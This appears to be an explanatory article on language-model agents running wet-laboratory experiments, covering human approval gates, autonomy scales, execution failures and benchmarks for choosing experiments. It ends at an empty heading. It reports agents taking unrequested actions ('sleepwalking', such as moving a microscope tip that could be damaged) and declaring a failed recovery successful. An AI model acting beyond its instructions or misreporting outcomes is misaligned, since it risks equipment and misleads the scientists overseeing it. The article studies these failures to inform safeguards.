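# Language-model agents in wet laboratories: the risks of delegating experimental decisions and where people should have to approve

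## What decisions can a wet laboratory hand to a language-model agent?

A wet laboratory handles physical material such as liquids, chemicals, cells and other biological samples. A language-model agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools. In a laboratory, those tools can include the software that controls the instruments. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, machines run them, and the results inform the next choice. These laboratories increasingly use agents as the interface to software, documents and protocols, which saves programmers from writing much task-specific code. But an agent's mistakes can do more harm in a laboratory than in text. A wrong command can damage equipment, waste scarce material or create a hazard, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) observes.

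Self-driving laboratories are older than language models. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, trace published examples back to 1982, when a system adjusted its own solvents to separate organic compounds. In 1988 a robotic arm optimised a reaction. Later the robot scientist Adam tested hypotheses about yeast genes, and its successor Eve looked for malaria drugs. In 2020 a mobile robot ran 688 experiments in eight days, guided by Bayesian search, a statistical method that uses the results so far to pick the next trials. Language models entered in 2023 with Coscientist, which combined GPT-4 with document search, code execution and laboratory automation, and ChemCrow, which gave a language model 18 chemistry tools. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, judge that both closed parts of the experimental loop, in a bounded apparatus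 and with experts close by. By 2026 agents were running whole campaigns, each a series of experiments towards one objective under one budget. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* describes agents that design molecules, test them on laboratory robots and revise the designs. An OpenAI model has designed and revised biology experiments in Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. In Shanghai, the agents of the AutoDNA platform carry work from design through hardware execution to revision, as 江 (2026) reports in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*.

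### One plate, from objective to claim

A laboratory can hand some of the many decisions in an experiment to an agent and keep the rest. A common unit of work is the 96-well plate, a plastic tray of small wells in eight rows of twelve, each holding its own reaction or sample. Chemists take a plate through the design-make-test-analyse cycle, in which they design a set of experiments, make the samples, test them on an instrument, and analyse the measurements to improve the next design. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) documents one plate in enough detail to follow each decision. The team, working in Toronto with an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, used 28 of the 96 wells to find the oxidant that best turns p-toluidine, a simple aromatic compound, into an azo dye.

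The first decision is the objective. The Toronto team wanted to find the well with the most product within a limited number of measurements. The wording of the objective matters because, with the hypochlorite-based oxidants, nearly all the starting material disappeared but little dye formed. An agent that competently followed an instruction to use up the starting material would have picked the wrong chemistry.

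Somebody also has to consider whether it is safe to mix these substances in this quantity and in this room, or at all. The Toronto software controlled which actions reached the instrument but did not address that question. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a chemical-safety assessment before people approve a campaign.

The agent itself proposed the conditions, six oxidant systems at four loadings each, based on the target reaction and the oxidants the laboratory had. Chemists then reviewed the proposal. Each oxidant had a row and each loading a column, and four control wells completed the plate. One held the starting material without any oxidant, two held it with only a catalyst, and one held plain solvent. Controls are easy to skimp on, but without them a laboratory can mistake a failure for a success. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) describes a screen in Google's work against the protein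 myoglobin, in which the system at first took a molecule for an improvement. Controls then showed that the molecule did not recognise the target at all. The Toronto plate had only one well per condition, so it gave no direct measure of how much each reaction varies from one attempt to the next.

People pipetted the reagents into the plate by hand, shook the sealed plate for 16 hours and stopped the reactions. Where a robot does the pipetting, this stage begins with the release of the batch. A batch is a set of experiments that a laboratory fixes and runs together before anyone sees a result, so releasing it commits the reagents for every well at once. The Toronto team delegated the measuring to the agent, which injected samples from one well at a time into an instrument that separates a mixture and identifies its components by mass. A researcher approved the objective, candidate wells, method,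 injection volume and budget once, and separately switched on the agent's permission to execute. During the longest stretch without a message from a researcher, 8 hours and 27 minutes, the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

Faults also require decisions. Two wells gave no usable data, and the agent flagged both as possible sample-transfer failures; it reran one, without success. It also judged that the instrument had drawn a poor sample from a third well, and the team left that well out of the final product measurements. Excluding a result is more delicate than retrying an injection, because an analyst who may discard wells after seeing their results can unintentionally bias the ranking. For later simulated runs on the same plate, the team put a rule in the prompt beforehand. Every well contained a known amount of a reference compound, and if the compound's signal fell below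 340,000, the agent was to retry the well once, then report it as unmeasurable and exclude it.

The step after analysis is choosing the next round, which is one cycle of designing a batch, running it and reading the results. Liu and colleagues describe this as the step that currently needs a person every time, and they set out to hand it to an agent. They delegated only a modest version of it, in which the agent chose which finished reaction to measure next but not which new reaction to make. The agent could also stop the campaign once it had answered the objective or used up the budget. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured, and after that the agent decided only the order of measurement and the repeats.

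The last decision is what to claim from the results. The agent ranked potassium permanganate far ahead of the other oxidants, with the highest loading best. The best wells of the next three systems reached 6.8 to 8.2% of the winning well's response, too close to rank given a measurement uncertainty of about 13%. Three organic chemists found the agent's identification of the dye consistent with the evidence, and the team then confirmed it by synthesising a pure sample. Even so, the winning well gave only about 30% of the theoretical yield, and Liu and colleagues report the screen as a relative ranking. "Permanganate is the best oxidant for this reaction" would be a larger claim, and whoever writes the conclusion chooses between the two.

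### Advice, requests and commands

A laboratory can let an agent make a decision without letting it carry the decision out. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026), a proposal for AI systems that do open-ended research, treats discovery capability and action authority as separate variables. A model may be good enough to propose an excellent experiment but have no permission to run it, while a robot may run a fixed protocol without choosing the research question. Here, action authority means the power to change the physical state of the laboratory without needing agreement from a person or another system. An agent's level of authority depends on the steps between the model's output and the movement of the pipette.

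Some agents only suggest conditions, and a chemist decides whether to use them. Chemist-X, which retrieves evidence and recommends reaction conditions, works this way. Such an agent has no authority to act, though its advice may shape everything that happens on the bench.

The agent may instead submit requests that software can refuse. In Toronto, each request named a well. Fixed software outside the model then checked that a person had approved the campaign, the well was on the approved list, budget remained, the method was the approved one and the instrument was free. If a check failed, the software returned an error message and nothing moved. The agent made 465 tool calls in the main campaign room, and the software refused or deferred 12 requests. It refused one because the agent tried to inject a sample before the researcher had enabled execution. The agent then posted that request in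 the shared project room for a person to review. Strictly speaking, this agent has no action authority either, since its requests must always pass checks outside the model. But it still makes a large share of the decisions, because the software checks whether a well is permitted and not whether it is a sensible one to measure.

In the remaining arrangement, the agent commands the instruments directly. It writes code or calls a driver, and the machine carries out the instruction, so if the agent gets a volume wrong, the machine dispenses the wrong amount. Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, which the company previewed in August 2026, would give agents a common driver layer for such devices. This arrangement overlaps somewhat with the request arrangement, because a driver that rejects an impossible temperature is a small check. The two are best distinguished by whether the model can change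 or bypass the rules for refusing instructions. The Toronto agent could not approve its own campaign, exceed its budget, delete records or edit the history of its own tool calls.

### Gates, monitoring and emergency stops

A gate is a point at which work stops until a stated condition is met. At a human gate, that condition is a person's approval. The phrase "human in the loop" is less precise, because people also use it for arrangements in which the work never waits for a human. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents for molecular science, defines a mandatory human gate as an intervention without which the ordinary workflow cannot continue. The survey excludes monitoring, later inspection, emergency stopping and the setting of initial constraints if the agent can otherwise proceed. For example, if the person responsible goes to lunch, work at a human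 gate waits for their approval. With only monitoring or an emergency stop, the work continues unwatched until someone returns.

The Toronto laboratory had all of these. Approval of the campaign was a gate. People could monitor the work through the shared room's live status display and log of tool calls. The researcher could withdraw the agent's permission to execute at any time, and the withdrawal took effect before the agent's next state-changing action. A *Stop* button cancelled the agent's current turn, and an *E-STOP* blocked all further submissions and froze the campaign until a person released it. Neither button interrupted an injection already running on the instrument, which is tolerable for a measurement of a few microlitres but less obviously so for a heater or a robotic arm. Liu and colleagues did not use either button during the physical campaign, so the buttons are untested in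 a real emergency.

A person can control an irreversible step only if the agent asks before taking it. Zhu and Cai point out that asking afterwards merely notifies the person.

### Levels of autonomy

Li and colleagues build a scale of autonomy on the count of gates. They consider three nested feedback loops. In the computational loop an agent revises a plan or a candidate molecule in the light of digital evidence. In the physical loop it designs or adapts an experiment, runs it and uses what comes back. In the scientific-agenda loop it picks new research questions from accumulated evidence. An agent scores 1 for a loop if it completes the loop with no mandatory human gate inside, and 0 otherwise. Its level for that piece of work is then

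level = 1 + computational + physical + agenda

and, since no agent can score for an outer loop without the inner ones, the levels run from L1 to L4.

On this scale, ChemCrow is L2 and Coscientist is L3. AutoLabs writes and corrects protocols ready for laboratory hardware, but it is L2 because a person must verify each protocol before it runs. No system in the survey reaches L4. The Toronto approval was given once, before the loop began, so it looks more like an initial constraint than an approval step inside the loop. If so, a system can rank fairly high on the scale even when what its agent may do is tightly limited, and the level is a poor guide to action authority.

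The level is also a poor guide to competence, as Li and colleagues say, because a system permitted to complete an L3 workflow may do it unreliably. They therefore suggest reporting the level together with the ratio of mandatory gates to consequential decisions, and how often the agent completes the loop.

Other authors number the levels differently. Tobias and Wahab describe an older scale adapted from the one for self-driving cars. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses its own scale for carrying out experiments.

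| Level | Li and colleagues | Tobias and Wahab | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists, or runs a fixed workflow | Machine help with defined tasks | Scripted execution or remote control |
| 2 | Revises a computational plan from digital evidence | Automates at least one intellectual step | Carries out protocols by sight |
| 3 | Runs a physical experiment and uses the feedback, with no gate | Runs whole research cycles; needs people only for anomalies | Adapts to measurements within an experiment |
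| 4 | Chooses and revises its own research questions | Writes protocols and adjusts hypotheses to results | Optimises hypotheses across batches and instruments |
| 5 | (no such level) | Does all the research towards goals that people set | (no such level) |

Tobias and Wahab place the robot scientists Adam and Eve, both older than any language-model agent, at level 4 of their scale. Li and colleagues find nothing at level 4 of theirs, so "a level 4 laboratory" means little unless the speaker names the scale.

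### Two positions on authority

One position is that an agent may interpret, choose and propose, but only people and fixed software should have the power to act. Liu and colleagues argue for a version of this in which a laboratory becomes more autonomous by defining where an agent may act, and the agent can neither access the instrument directly nor change its own limits. Similarly, in the control system that Zhang and colleagues propose, every action would pass through the same safety check before reaching a device, and the device's own interlocks would work however confident the model is.

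The main competing view is that a laboratory should give an agent more authority as it proves reliable. Zhu and Cai call this justified delegation. Their rule of thumb is to widen an agent's scope only where there is evidence that it stays within its permissions, that people can trace what it did, that failures are detected, and that it can return to a safe state. *Discovery Foundation Models* sketches a similar path from observing and proposing, through simulation and approval, to execution. On this view, permission applies to a particular action in a particular setting, and people can narrow it if performance declines. Zhu and Cai allow that a more capable agent may deserve less authority if its actions are harder to verify.

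The two positions recommend much the same set-up on an agent's first day in a new laboratory, but they disagree about what should change after a thousand clean runs on an instrument. For the rival position, that record can be a reason to let the agent use the instrument without asking. Someone who wants to keep authority outside the model can accept the same record as a reason to approve larger budgets and longer lists of permitted wells, but would still require approval from outside the model before anything moves.

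## How do agents fail when they carry out laboratory work?

A thousand runs with no reported errors are good evidence that an agent is reliable only if someone would have noticed the errors. In a wet laboratory they might not, because mistakes in handling liquids can leave little trace. Suppose an agent has to add 20 microlitres of an enzyme to one well. It may write 2 microlitres into the protocol (the step-by-step procedure), leave out the mixing step, or confuse the enzyme with its buffer. It may write a correct protocol but send a bad command, such as telling the pipette to dispense before it has picked up a tip. Even with a correct command, the pipette may draw up a bubble and deliver only 12 microlitres. If the instrument then reports an error, the agent may mistake this for a software fault and try again. The agent may also complete the transfer correctly, then mix the neighbouring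 wells without being asked.

An execution failure can arise in the protocol, the command, the physical operation, the diagnosis, or a departure from instructions, and these need different fixes. A better model is less likely to write 2 instead of 20, but it still cannot detect a bubble that no instrument recorded.

### Protocols that look right on paper

Protocol errors are the easiest to study because models can be tested for them without a laboratory. Benchling, which sells software to biotechnology firms, created *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a set of 149 tasks from 96 protocols in nine areas of biology. Scientists had altered published protocols to work in their own laboratories, with different instruments or substitute reagents. Benchling had experts review those alterations and turned them into questions. Singhal reports in *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* that Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%,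 GPT-5.6 47.1% and Kimi K3 45.7%.

Singhal, Benchling's president, describes answers that sound sensible but ignore how experiments behave. Some models accepted a measurement without asking about calibration. Others treated a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it was not, or overlooked a small change in handling that can ruin an experiment. Benchling has a stake in this finding because it offers to help companies evaluate and improve their AI. In the benchmark's favour, its tasks come from changes that scientists really made, whereas in several older tests the model has to find a mistake planted in a protocol.

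OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench tests whether models can work out why an experiment failed. Scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 protocols they had used themselves, then wrote three questions on each. Each question introduces a realistic error, such as poor technique in blending a sample, and describes the failed result. OpenAI reported in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that every model it tested scored below 36.4%, the score of the 80th-percentile human expert. Those models are now old, but the human scores still show that the test is hard, since most of the twelve experts who took it scored 36.4% or lower.

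Newer models still struggle to produce a whole procedure. *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) covers molecular cloning, in which biologists join pieces of DNA and copy them inside cells. On tasks that required a working protocol, GPT-6 Astra passed 27.0%, Claude Opus 5.5 19.0% and GPT-6.1 Sol 16.4%. Failed attempts often got a good deal right, but a few wrong decisions ruined them. If a protocol needs 20 independent decisions and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, the whole protocol is right only 36% of the time. At 99% per decision, the figure rises to 82%. Modest gains in a model could therefore improve complete protocols a great deal, but a model that scores well on single questions can still do poorly on whole experiments. *BioProBench*, which draws on 27,000 human-written protocols, found a similar problem. The ten models it tested had a good general understanding of protocols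 but struggled with the strict order and accuracy that protocols demand.

### Bad commands and "sleepwalking" at a microscope

The most detailed record of command failures comes from *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy* (Mandal, Soni and colleagues, 2025), which tested an agent on a real atomic force microscope. The instrument maps a surface by moving a fine tip across it on a flexible arm, the cantilever. The agent's planning model read each request and passed it to one of two sub-agents. One operated the microscope by writing and running Python code, and the other improved and analysed the images. The test set, AFMBench, had 56 basic and 44 advanced tasks. Of these 100 tasks, 69 needed more than one tool and 17 needed both sub-agents.

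The team tested each of four models three times on every task. GPT-4o succeeded on 65% of tasks and GPT-3.5 on 32.8%. GPT-4o succeeded on 88.3% of tasks that required only the instrument's documentation, but on 56.7% of calculation tasks and 33.3% of analysis tasks. It did worse when tasks combined skills, succeeding on 36.7% of those that combined documentation with calculation and 23.3% of those that combined documentation with analysis. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.3 failed all of these combined tasks.

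| Model | Attempts with an error | Most common errors, as a share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29% | Faulty code, 21.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.6% | Wrong sub-agent, 28.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.6% | Faulty code, 32.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.6% | Faulty code, 32.0%; wrong sub-agent, 27.3% |

Faulty code here means commands with badly formed arguments, or scripts that still did not run after up to 20 rounds of debugging. These failures are a nuisance, but they are usually easy to notice because the script stops.

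Mandal and colleagues conclude from Claude's result that knowing a subject does not predict the ability to run experiments in it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had beaten the other models in earlier question-and-answer tests on materials science, yet GPT-4o clearly outperformed it at the microscope. The original framework probably did not cause the gap, because the team got consistent results after rebuilding the connection between Claude and the instrument with different software. Their conclusion is reasonable, but more than half of Claude's errors came from assigning a task to the wrong sub-agent. These coordination failures show little about whether the model understood microscopy.

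The most widely reported failure is that agents take actions beyond their instructions, possibly by following memorised patterns, which Mandal and colleagues call "sleepwalking". In one task GPT-4o was only supposed to change the cantilever, but it also moved the tip in ways that could have damaged it. In another it was asked to capture an image and calculate friction, and it took further actions that were not requested. GPT-4o failed to follow instructions in 5.7% of its attempts, or about 17 in 300, and the other models had such failures too. Sometimes the final answer was still correct, so a laboratory that checked only results would have missed the unauthorised movement. A list of forbidden commands might not have stopped it either, because the team had classed control of the tip as a general operation that the agent could perform.

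The same agent successfully tuned the microscope's feedback settings over 15 rounds of three images each, until forward and backward scans of the same line agreed closely. It also measured friction at six loads and plotted the result without help. But GPT-4o finished either part of a job or all of it, depending on how the request was phrased.

AFMBench's percentages are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026, because the benchmark tests microscopy on solid surfaces, which involves no pipetting, and all four of its models date from 2024 or earlier. In the more recent Toronto campaign, the software refused or deferred 2.6% of the agent's tool calls as bad or premature, though that agent had an easier job because it wrote no instrument code. There is little newer evidence on sleepwalking, and some of it suggests the opposite tendency. An agent tuning lasers in 2026 at QuEra Computing, which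 builds quantum computers, often stopped and waited for a person before steps that looked even slightly risky.

### Hidden faults in a simulated laboratory

*Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on eleven kinds of physical task, including work in a simulated automated biology laboratory. Ten templates for drug-screening experiments, combined with random numbers, set the target wells, the starting volumes and concentrations, the supply of pipette tips and the orientation of the plates. The simulator then introduces unannounced problems: the camera's view may be blocked, consumables may be missing, equipment may drift or lag, or an action may take only partial effect.

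The agent receives a goal, a list of permitted operations and a budget. It performs one operation at a time, such as drawing up liquid, shaking a plate or running the plate reader. It cannot look up what a well contains, so it has to work this out from camera views, instrument screens and readings. If a dispense may have delivered only half the liquid, the agent should get a fresh view of the well before trying again, because repeating the full dispense could leave one and a half times the intended volume.

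Dai and colleagues score each experiment on six components, each between 0 and 1:

score = 0.30 × liquid goals met + 0.20 × checking by camera + 0.15 × recovery from faults + 0.15 × efficiency + 0.10 × safety + 0.10 × correct low-level commands

Each model ran inside a harness, the software that passes the model's tool calls to the devices and returns the results. The average scores below are percentages.

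| Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 76.45 | 73.80 | not run |
| Claude Code | not run | not run | 72.30 |
| Pi | 81.43 | 58.97 | 82.18 |
| Hermes | 85.21 | not run | 77.86 |
| Factory Droid | 67.96 | not run | 69.43 |

These numbers are weighted scores, not success rates. An agent that never got the liquids right could in principle still score 70 points from the other five components. Dai and colleagues also define a strict verdict, under which an experiment fails if any scientific goal is out of tolerance, the pipette ends up dirty or an uncertain effect stays unresolved. But they rank the systems by the weighted score, so readers can't tell from the winning score of 85.21 how many experiments succeeded.

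The harness affected scores as much as the model did. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 17 points higher in Hermes than in Factory Droid. GPT-6 Astra, the newer model, scored lower than Sol in the two harnesses that ran both models. Each system was tested on only 10 to 30 cases, so some of these differences are probably noise, but the table gives no reason to assume that a newer model will handle hidden faults better.

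Poor visual perception causes some of these failures. In the benchmark's LEGO-building tasks, which are also simulated, models could not perceive misalignments of a few millimetres even from several camera angles, although LEGO bricks are much easier to see than a bubble in a clear liquid. GPT-6 treated a larger drift of 21 millimetres as minor settling and kept using the old coordinates. After the supporting bricks had moved by about 7 centimetres, Opus 5 declared the recovery successful and planned its next placement at the old spot.

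Models also made timing errors when they controlled two robot arms. In the biology laboratory, one arm pipettes while the other carries plates between instruments. In the LEGO tasks, either arm can do either job. Across these settings, the models used both arms in 15 cases and failed in 7. GPT-6's failures were collisions. Opus 5 failed mostly because one arm didn't steady what the other was working on, and once because it did the steps in the wrong order, even though each command in such a sequence may be valid.

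### Foam at Genentech

The plainest case of a wrong diagnosis comes from a real laboratory. Genentech, a biotechnology company, tested Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard on a routine assay that measures the protein in a sample, using a liquid handler, a robotic arm and a plate reader. noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary of the trial partners' reports, describes the test. Claude had to find the pipetting speed at which the robot's transfers best matched those of a human expert on the same plate. It settled on about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for a solution of bovine serum albumin, a common laboratory protein. Genentech's automation experts found both values reasonable. Claude also recovered unaided when the pipette failed to pick up a tip and when it failed to detect liquid properly.

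Then the protein solution foamed. Bubbles distort the volume a pipette draws up, interfere with the sensors that detect the liquid's surface, and corrupt the final optical reading. When the instrument reported an error, Claude retried in the same well with different settings, which agitated the liquid and made more bubbles. Anthropic says researchers had to guide the model to recognize that the failure was physical and not a software bug. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D*, gives the same account. The researchers explained that bubbles had caused the error and that the remedy was to move to a clean well and mix less. Claude followed this advice for the rest of the run, and the lesson went into reusable instructions for handling liquids.

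Retrying is a sound habit in software, where a second attempt at a dropped connection does no harm, but retrying a step at the bench physically changes the sample. In Genentech's case, the instrument raised an alarm, but the agent lacked the knowledge to respond properly until an expert supplied it in a few sentences. This single episode doesn't show how often such failures happen. QuEra found the same weakness in its agent, which could not diagnose physical faults in the laser hardware because it understood the apparatus only through its code.

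Automata (2026), a maker of laboratory automation, gives a counter-example in a demonstration where someone has left a piece of labware in the wrong slot. Automata's scheduling platform detects the discrepancy and calls Claude, which diagnoses the fault and prescribes a fix. The platform then replans the run without an operator. This is a vendor showing one fault, and the task differed from the one at Genentech. The platform had already turned the physical problem into a statement about which object was in which slot before it called Claude, whereas nobody had done that for the foam.

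### Six planned faults at Carnegie Mellon

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested the same standard by deliberately creating six problems. They used a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robotic arm and several cameras, spread across three computers with incompatible interfaces. They removed a plate, rotated a plate, made the plate reader busy, disconnected a camera, made a device unreachable and left an emergency stop active. In all six cases, the run was blocked before any device moved.

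A 96-well plate rotated by 180 degrees still fits its holder, but the corner well A1 is now where H12 should be. The machine's readings are accurate, but nearly all of them are assigned to the wrong sample. Without a check on the plate's orientation, only the control readings might reveal the error.

It is less clear whether the agent or the software around it deserves the credit. noze attributes the blocks to limits in the drivers, the software layer between agent and device. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, a blog essay about the trials, says only that "the system" blocked the faults. The result therefore supports the checks around the agent at least as much as the agent's own judgement. Software can also detect all six faults before the run starts, by checking whether the reader is free or the camera responds, unlike foam, which appears once liquid is moving. Even if the six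 were a random sample of all possible faults, which they are not, blocking all of them would be compatible at 95% confidence with a system that misses as many as 39% of possible faults.

The next experiment was a better test of the agent's judgement. It measured a dose-response curve, which shows how a signal changes as the concentration of a substance rises, using a coloured dye in place of a drug. The planned top concentration, 200 micrograms per millilitre, was so high that it saturated the reading, but an error like this in the protocol would not stop any instrument from running. The curve fitted the data poorly, with an R² below 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. The agent discarded the plate, halved the top concentration, ran a fresh plate and accepted the new result without a person's involvement, as the team had designed the workflow to allow. This worked because saturation shows up in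 the data, where a simple threshold can detect it. The error wasted one plate, which was inexpensive because it held only dye.

### Why a silent failure is worse than a crash

A silent failure is a physical error that raises no alarm and yields data that look normal. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* describes one that Tetsuwan Scientific, another of Anthropic's partners, encountered while improving its software's predictions of pipetting precision. The company measured 9,143 dispenses under 1,508 conditions, then found that roughly a third of the variation came from water evaporating from the wells at the edge of the plate. Tetsuwan's staff already knew about this effect but were surprised by its size. No machine had malfunctioned, and an agent using the uncorrected data would have continued to mistake the effects of evaporation for pipetting error.

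When an instrument crashes, the laboratory loses the sample and perhaps a night's work, but everyone knows it happened. A silent failure still produces a reading, and a self-driving laboratory uses that reading to choose what to do next. For example, an agent might be looking for the conditions that give the strongest signal. If evaporation concentrates one edge well and raises its reading by a fifth, the agent picks that well as the best and builds the next round around its conditions. Such mistakes are to be expected, because picking the highest of many readings tends to pick wells whose errors raised them. Errors that lower a reading are harder to notice. If a reagent is only half delivered, a good condition looks poor and the agent moves on, and no later result corrects the mistake because nobody tries that condition again.

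Even rare liquid-handling errors can affect most plates. If each well has an independent 1 in 100 chance of such an error, a full 96-well plate will contain at least one about 62% of the time. Measuring the suspect well again will not help, because the liquid in it is still wrong and the second reading will agree with the first. Somebody has to prepare the sample again.

In QuEra's laser work, an agent developed an ordinary script that then ran without a language model and restored the laser's frequency in 695 of 700 trials. In the other five, the script did not report success. This is a better kind of failure than settling on a wrong frequency and reporting it as correct, because a laboratory can plan for failures that aren't reported as successes.

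### Better models or better sensors

Some of these faults should become less common as models improve. Wrong volumes, missing steps, faulty code and commands in the wrong order are all errors of knowledge or attention. When operating the microscope, GPT-4o made fewer than half as many errors as GPT-3.5. Misdiagnosis should also become less common when the instrument has raised an alarm, as it had at Genentech. Sleepwalking probably will too, though more capable models could also find more things to do that nobody asked for, and AFMBench is too old to settle the question.

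Detecting other faults requires additional measurements. If a pipette delivers 12 microlitres instead of 20 and nothing measures the difference, a more capable model is no better at detecting the error, because it has the same data. A balance under the plate would show the missing liquid, a pressure sensor in the pipette might catch the bubble, and a barcode on every tube makes a swap easier to notice. A reference compound can serve the same purpose. The Toronto team put one in each well, and a weak signal from it exposed a bad sample that might otherwise have been mistaken for a bad reaction.

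A model that is better at interpreting images is enough to catch a shifted brick or a foaming well if the camera image shows the evidence. If the evidence is too small or out of view, the laboratory needs a better camera or another angle.

A good model can also make up for a missing sensor by designing the experiment differently. Tetsuwan's remedies for its evaporation problem included measuring blanks, filling the wells to a constant volume beforehand and randomising the order of dispensing. Such measures mainly require extra wells and time. They are especially useful against contamination, because a trace of one sample carried into the next well looks just like a weak but real signal, and often the only sign of it is a nonzero reading in a blank well.

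## Do agents choose the next experiment well?

An agent can carry out an experiment perfectly and still have chosen the wrong one. The same poor yield can result from a half-filled well or a badly chosen experiment. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, warn that a single overall score therefore cannot show whether the execution or the choice of experiment needs fixing.

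To study an agent's choices separately from the lab work, researchers usually replay a finished experiment. They hide its measurements, let the agent ask for some of them, and return the recorded values. A replay involves no new lab work that could go wrong, so a weak result comes from the agent's choices or from bad luck. But the agent can only ask for things the original laboratory measured.

### Bayesian optimisation, the standard rival

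Laboratories had a good method for choosing experiments before language models existed. Bayesian optimisation has two parts, which Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, call the surrogate model and the acquisition function. The surrogate is a statistical model fitted to the results so far. It predicts the result of every untested candidate and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The acquisition function is a rule that turns those two numbers into one score, and the laboratory runs the candidate with the highest score. A common rule, the upper confidence bound, is

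score = predicted result + k × uncertainty

Suppose the model predicts a 60% yield for reaction A, give or take 2 points, and 50% for reaction B, give or take 15. The software scores each reaction by adding k times the uncertainty to the predicted yield. With k = 1, A scores 62 and B scores 65, so the laboratory runs B, whose yield might be much higher than predicted. With k = 0, it would run A and learn little. After each result, the software refits the model and rescores the candidates. One popular model, the Gaussian process, is based on the assumption that similar candidates give similar results, so its uncertainty is small near the points already measured and grows with distance.

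The method starts with no chemical information, so nothing in it favours permanganate, a strong oxidant, until results come in. Somebody also has to describe each candidate in numbers, and a poor description gives unlike candidates similar values. The method maximises whatever number it receives, even if that number measures the wrong thing.

A language model can help choose experiments because it has absorbed much of the published chemistry and biology, which it can use before the first measurement, and because it can read an objective in plain words. But it lacks a dependable estimate of its own uncertainty. It will give a percentage if asked, but that percentage may not match how often it is right. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) reports that a widely used form of reinforcement learning makes models overconfident about outcomes that depend partly on chance, and its tests include predicting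 the effects of gene-silencing experiments. Without a trustworthy estimate of uncertainty, an agent has no sound way to decide when an experiment that will probably fail is still worth running.

The two approaches can also work together, since an agent that writes code can build a Bayesian optimiser for itself and take its advice.

### Autonomous Science Bench

In *Autonomous Science Bench*, Wen and Liu (2026) gave agents that freedom. The benchmark, released in October 2026, contains six campaigns built on published experiments. The agent starts with a small set of measured designs and orders batches of a fixed size over three or four rounds. It sees results only for the designs it orders and cannot order the same design twice. Five campaigns return recorded measurements, and the propylene campaign uses a simulation from the original study.

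| Campaign | Looking for | Rounds × batch | Candidates | Trials passed, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclease | Active variants of a DNA-cutting enzyme | 4 × 96 | 20,000 | 8 |
| Biosensor | Selective sensor variants | 3 × 10 | 677 | 7 |
| Propylene | Alloys that turn carbon dioxide into propylene | 3 × 20 | 736 | 6 |
| Suzuki | Conditions for a carbon-coupling reaction | 4 × 48 | 2,764 | 12 |
| Oxygen evolution | Metal-oxide catalysts | 4 × 48 | 3,419 | 13 |
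| Coercivity | Magnetic iron-cobalt-nickel alloys | 4 × 16 | 604 | 5 |

An agent has to clear two pass marks, which Wen and Liu call gates although no work waits at them. The discovery gate scores the designs the agent measured. In the propylene campaign, for instance, at least 7 of its 60 choices must be good ones. The learning gate scores a small program that the agent hands in at the end, which must rank designs the agent could never order. The ranking score is

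score = (1/Z) × sum over the top k places of [merit of the design in place i ÷ log₂(i + 1)]

Z scales the score so that a perfect ranking gets 1. A design ranked first gets full weight and one ranked third gets half, so the program scores highest when it ranks the best designs first.

A strategy can meet one mark and miss the other. One that ignored its own measurements found enough good biosensors but failed the learning gate. The Bayesian optimisation protocol from the original propylene study passed the learning gate but found only 57% of the good alloys required.

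Wen and Liu ran each of ten models three times on every campaign, usually inside its vendor's own coding agent.

| Model | Trials passed, of 18 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13 | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12 | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8 | 44% |
| Muse Wonder | 7 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5 | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 11% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 2 | 11% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 1 | 6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 1 | 6% |
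| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0% |

By the second round, even the agents whose trials eventually failed were picking good designs 2.0 to 7.6 times as often as random selection would. Many of these trials failed because the agent searched too narrowly. In one nuclease trial, Sonnet 5.5 found 195 active enzymes, enough to satisfy that part of the discovery gate, but many were near-copies of each other, so they covered only 142 of the required 175 families. Knowledge from the literature helps an agent start well, but it can also keep the agent in regions that others have already explored. In the coercivity campaign, the best alloys lie in two separate regions, and the published literature points to only one of them. In 9 of the 30 trials, the agent never reached the other.

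Each campaign comes with a reference solution, a script that follows a strategy a scientist in the field would recognise, such as spreading the first measurements widely and then concentrating on the best area. The script passed all six campaigns, but this is not a fair comparison with the agents, because Wen and Liu set the pass marks so that the script would clear them by at least 10%. When they reshuffled the Suzuki data, the script passed 18 of 24 versions. They also ran Bayesian optimisers while setting the marks and deliberately allowed such methods to pass. However, the ten ranked entries are all agents, so the ranking does not show whether GPT-6 Astra chooses better than a well-tuned optimiser. All the data come from published studies, which the models may have partly memorised.

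### The Toronto plate, replayed

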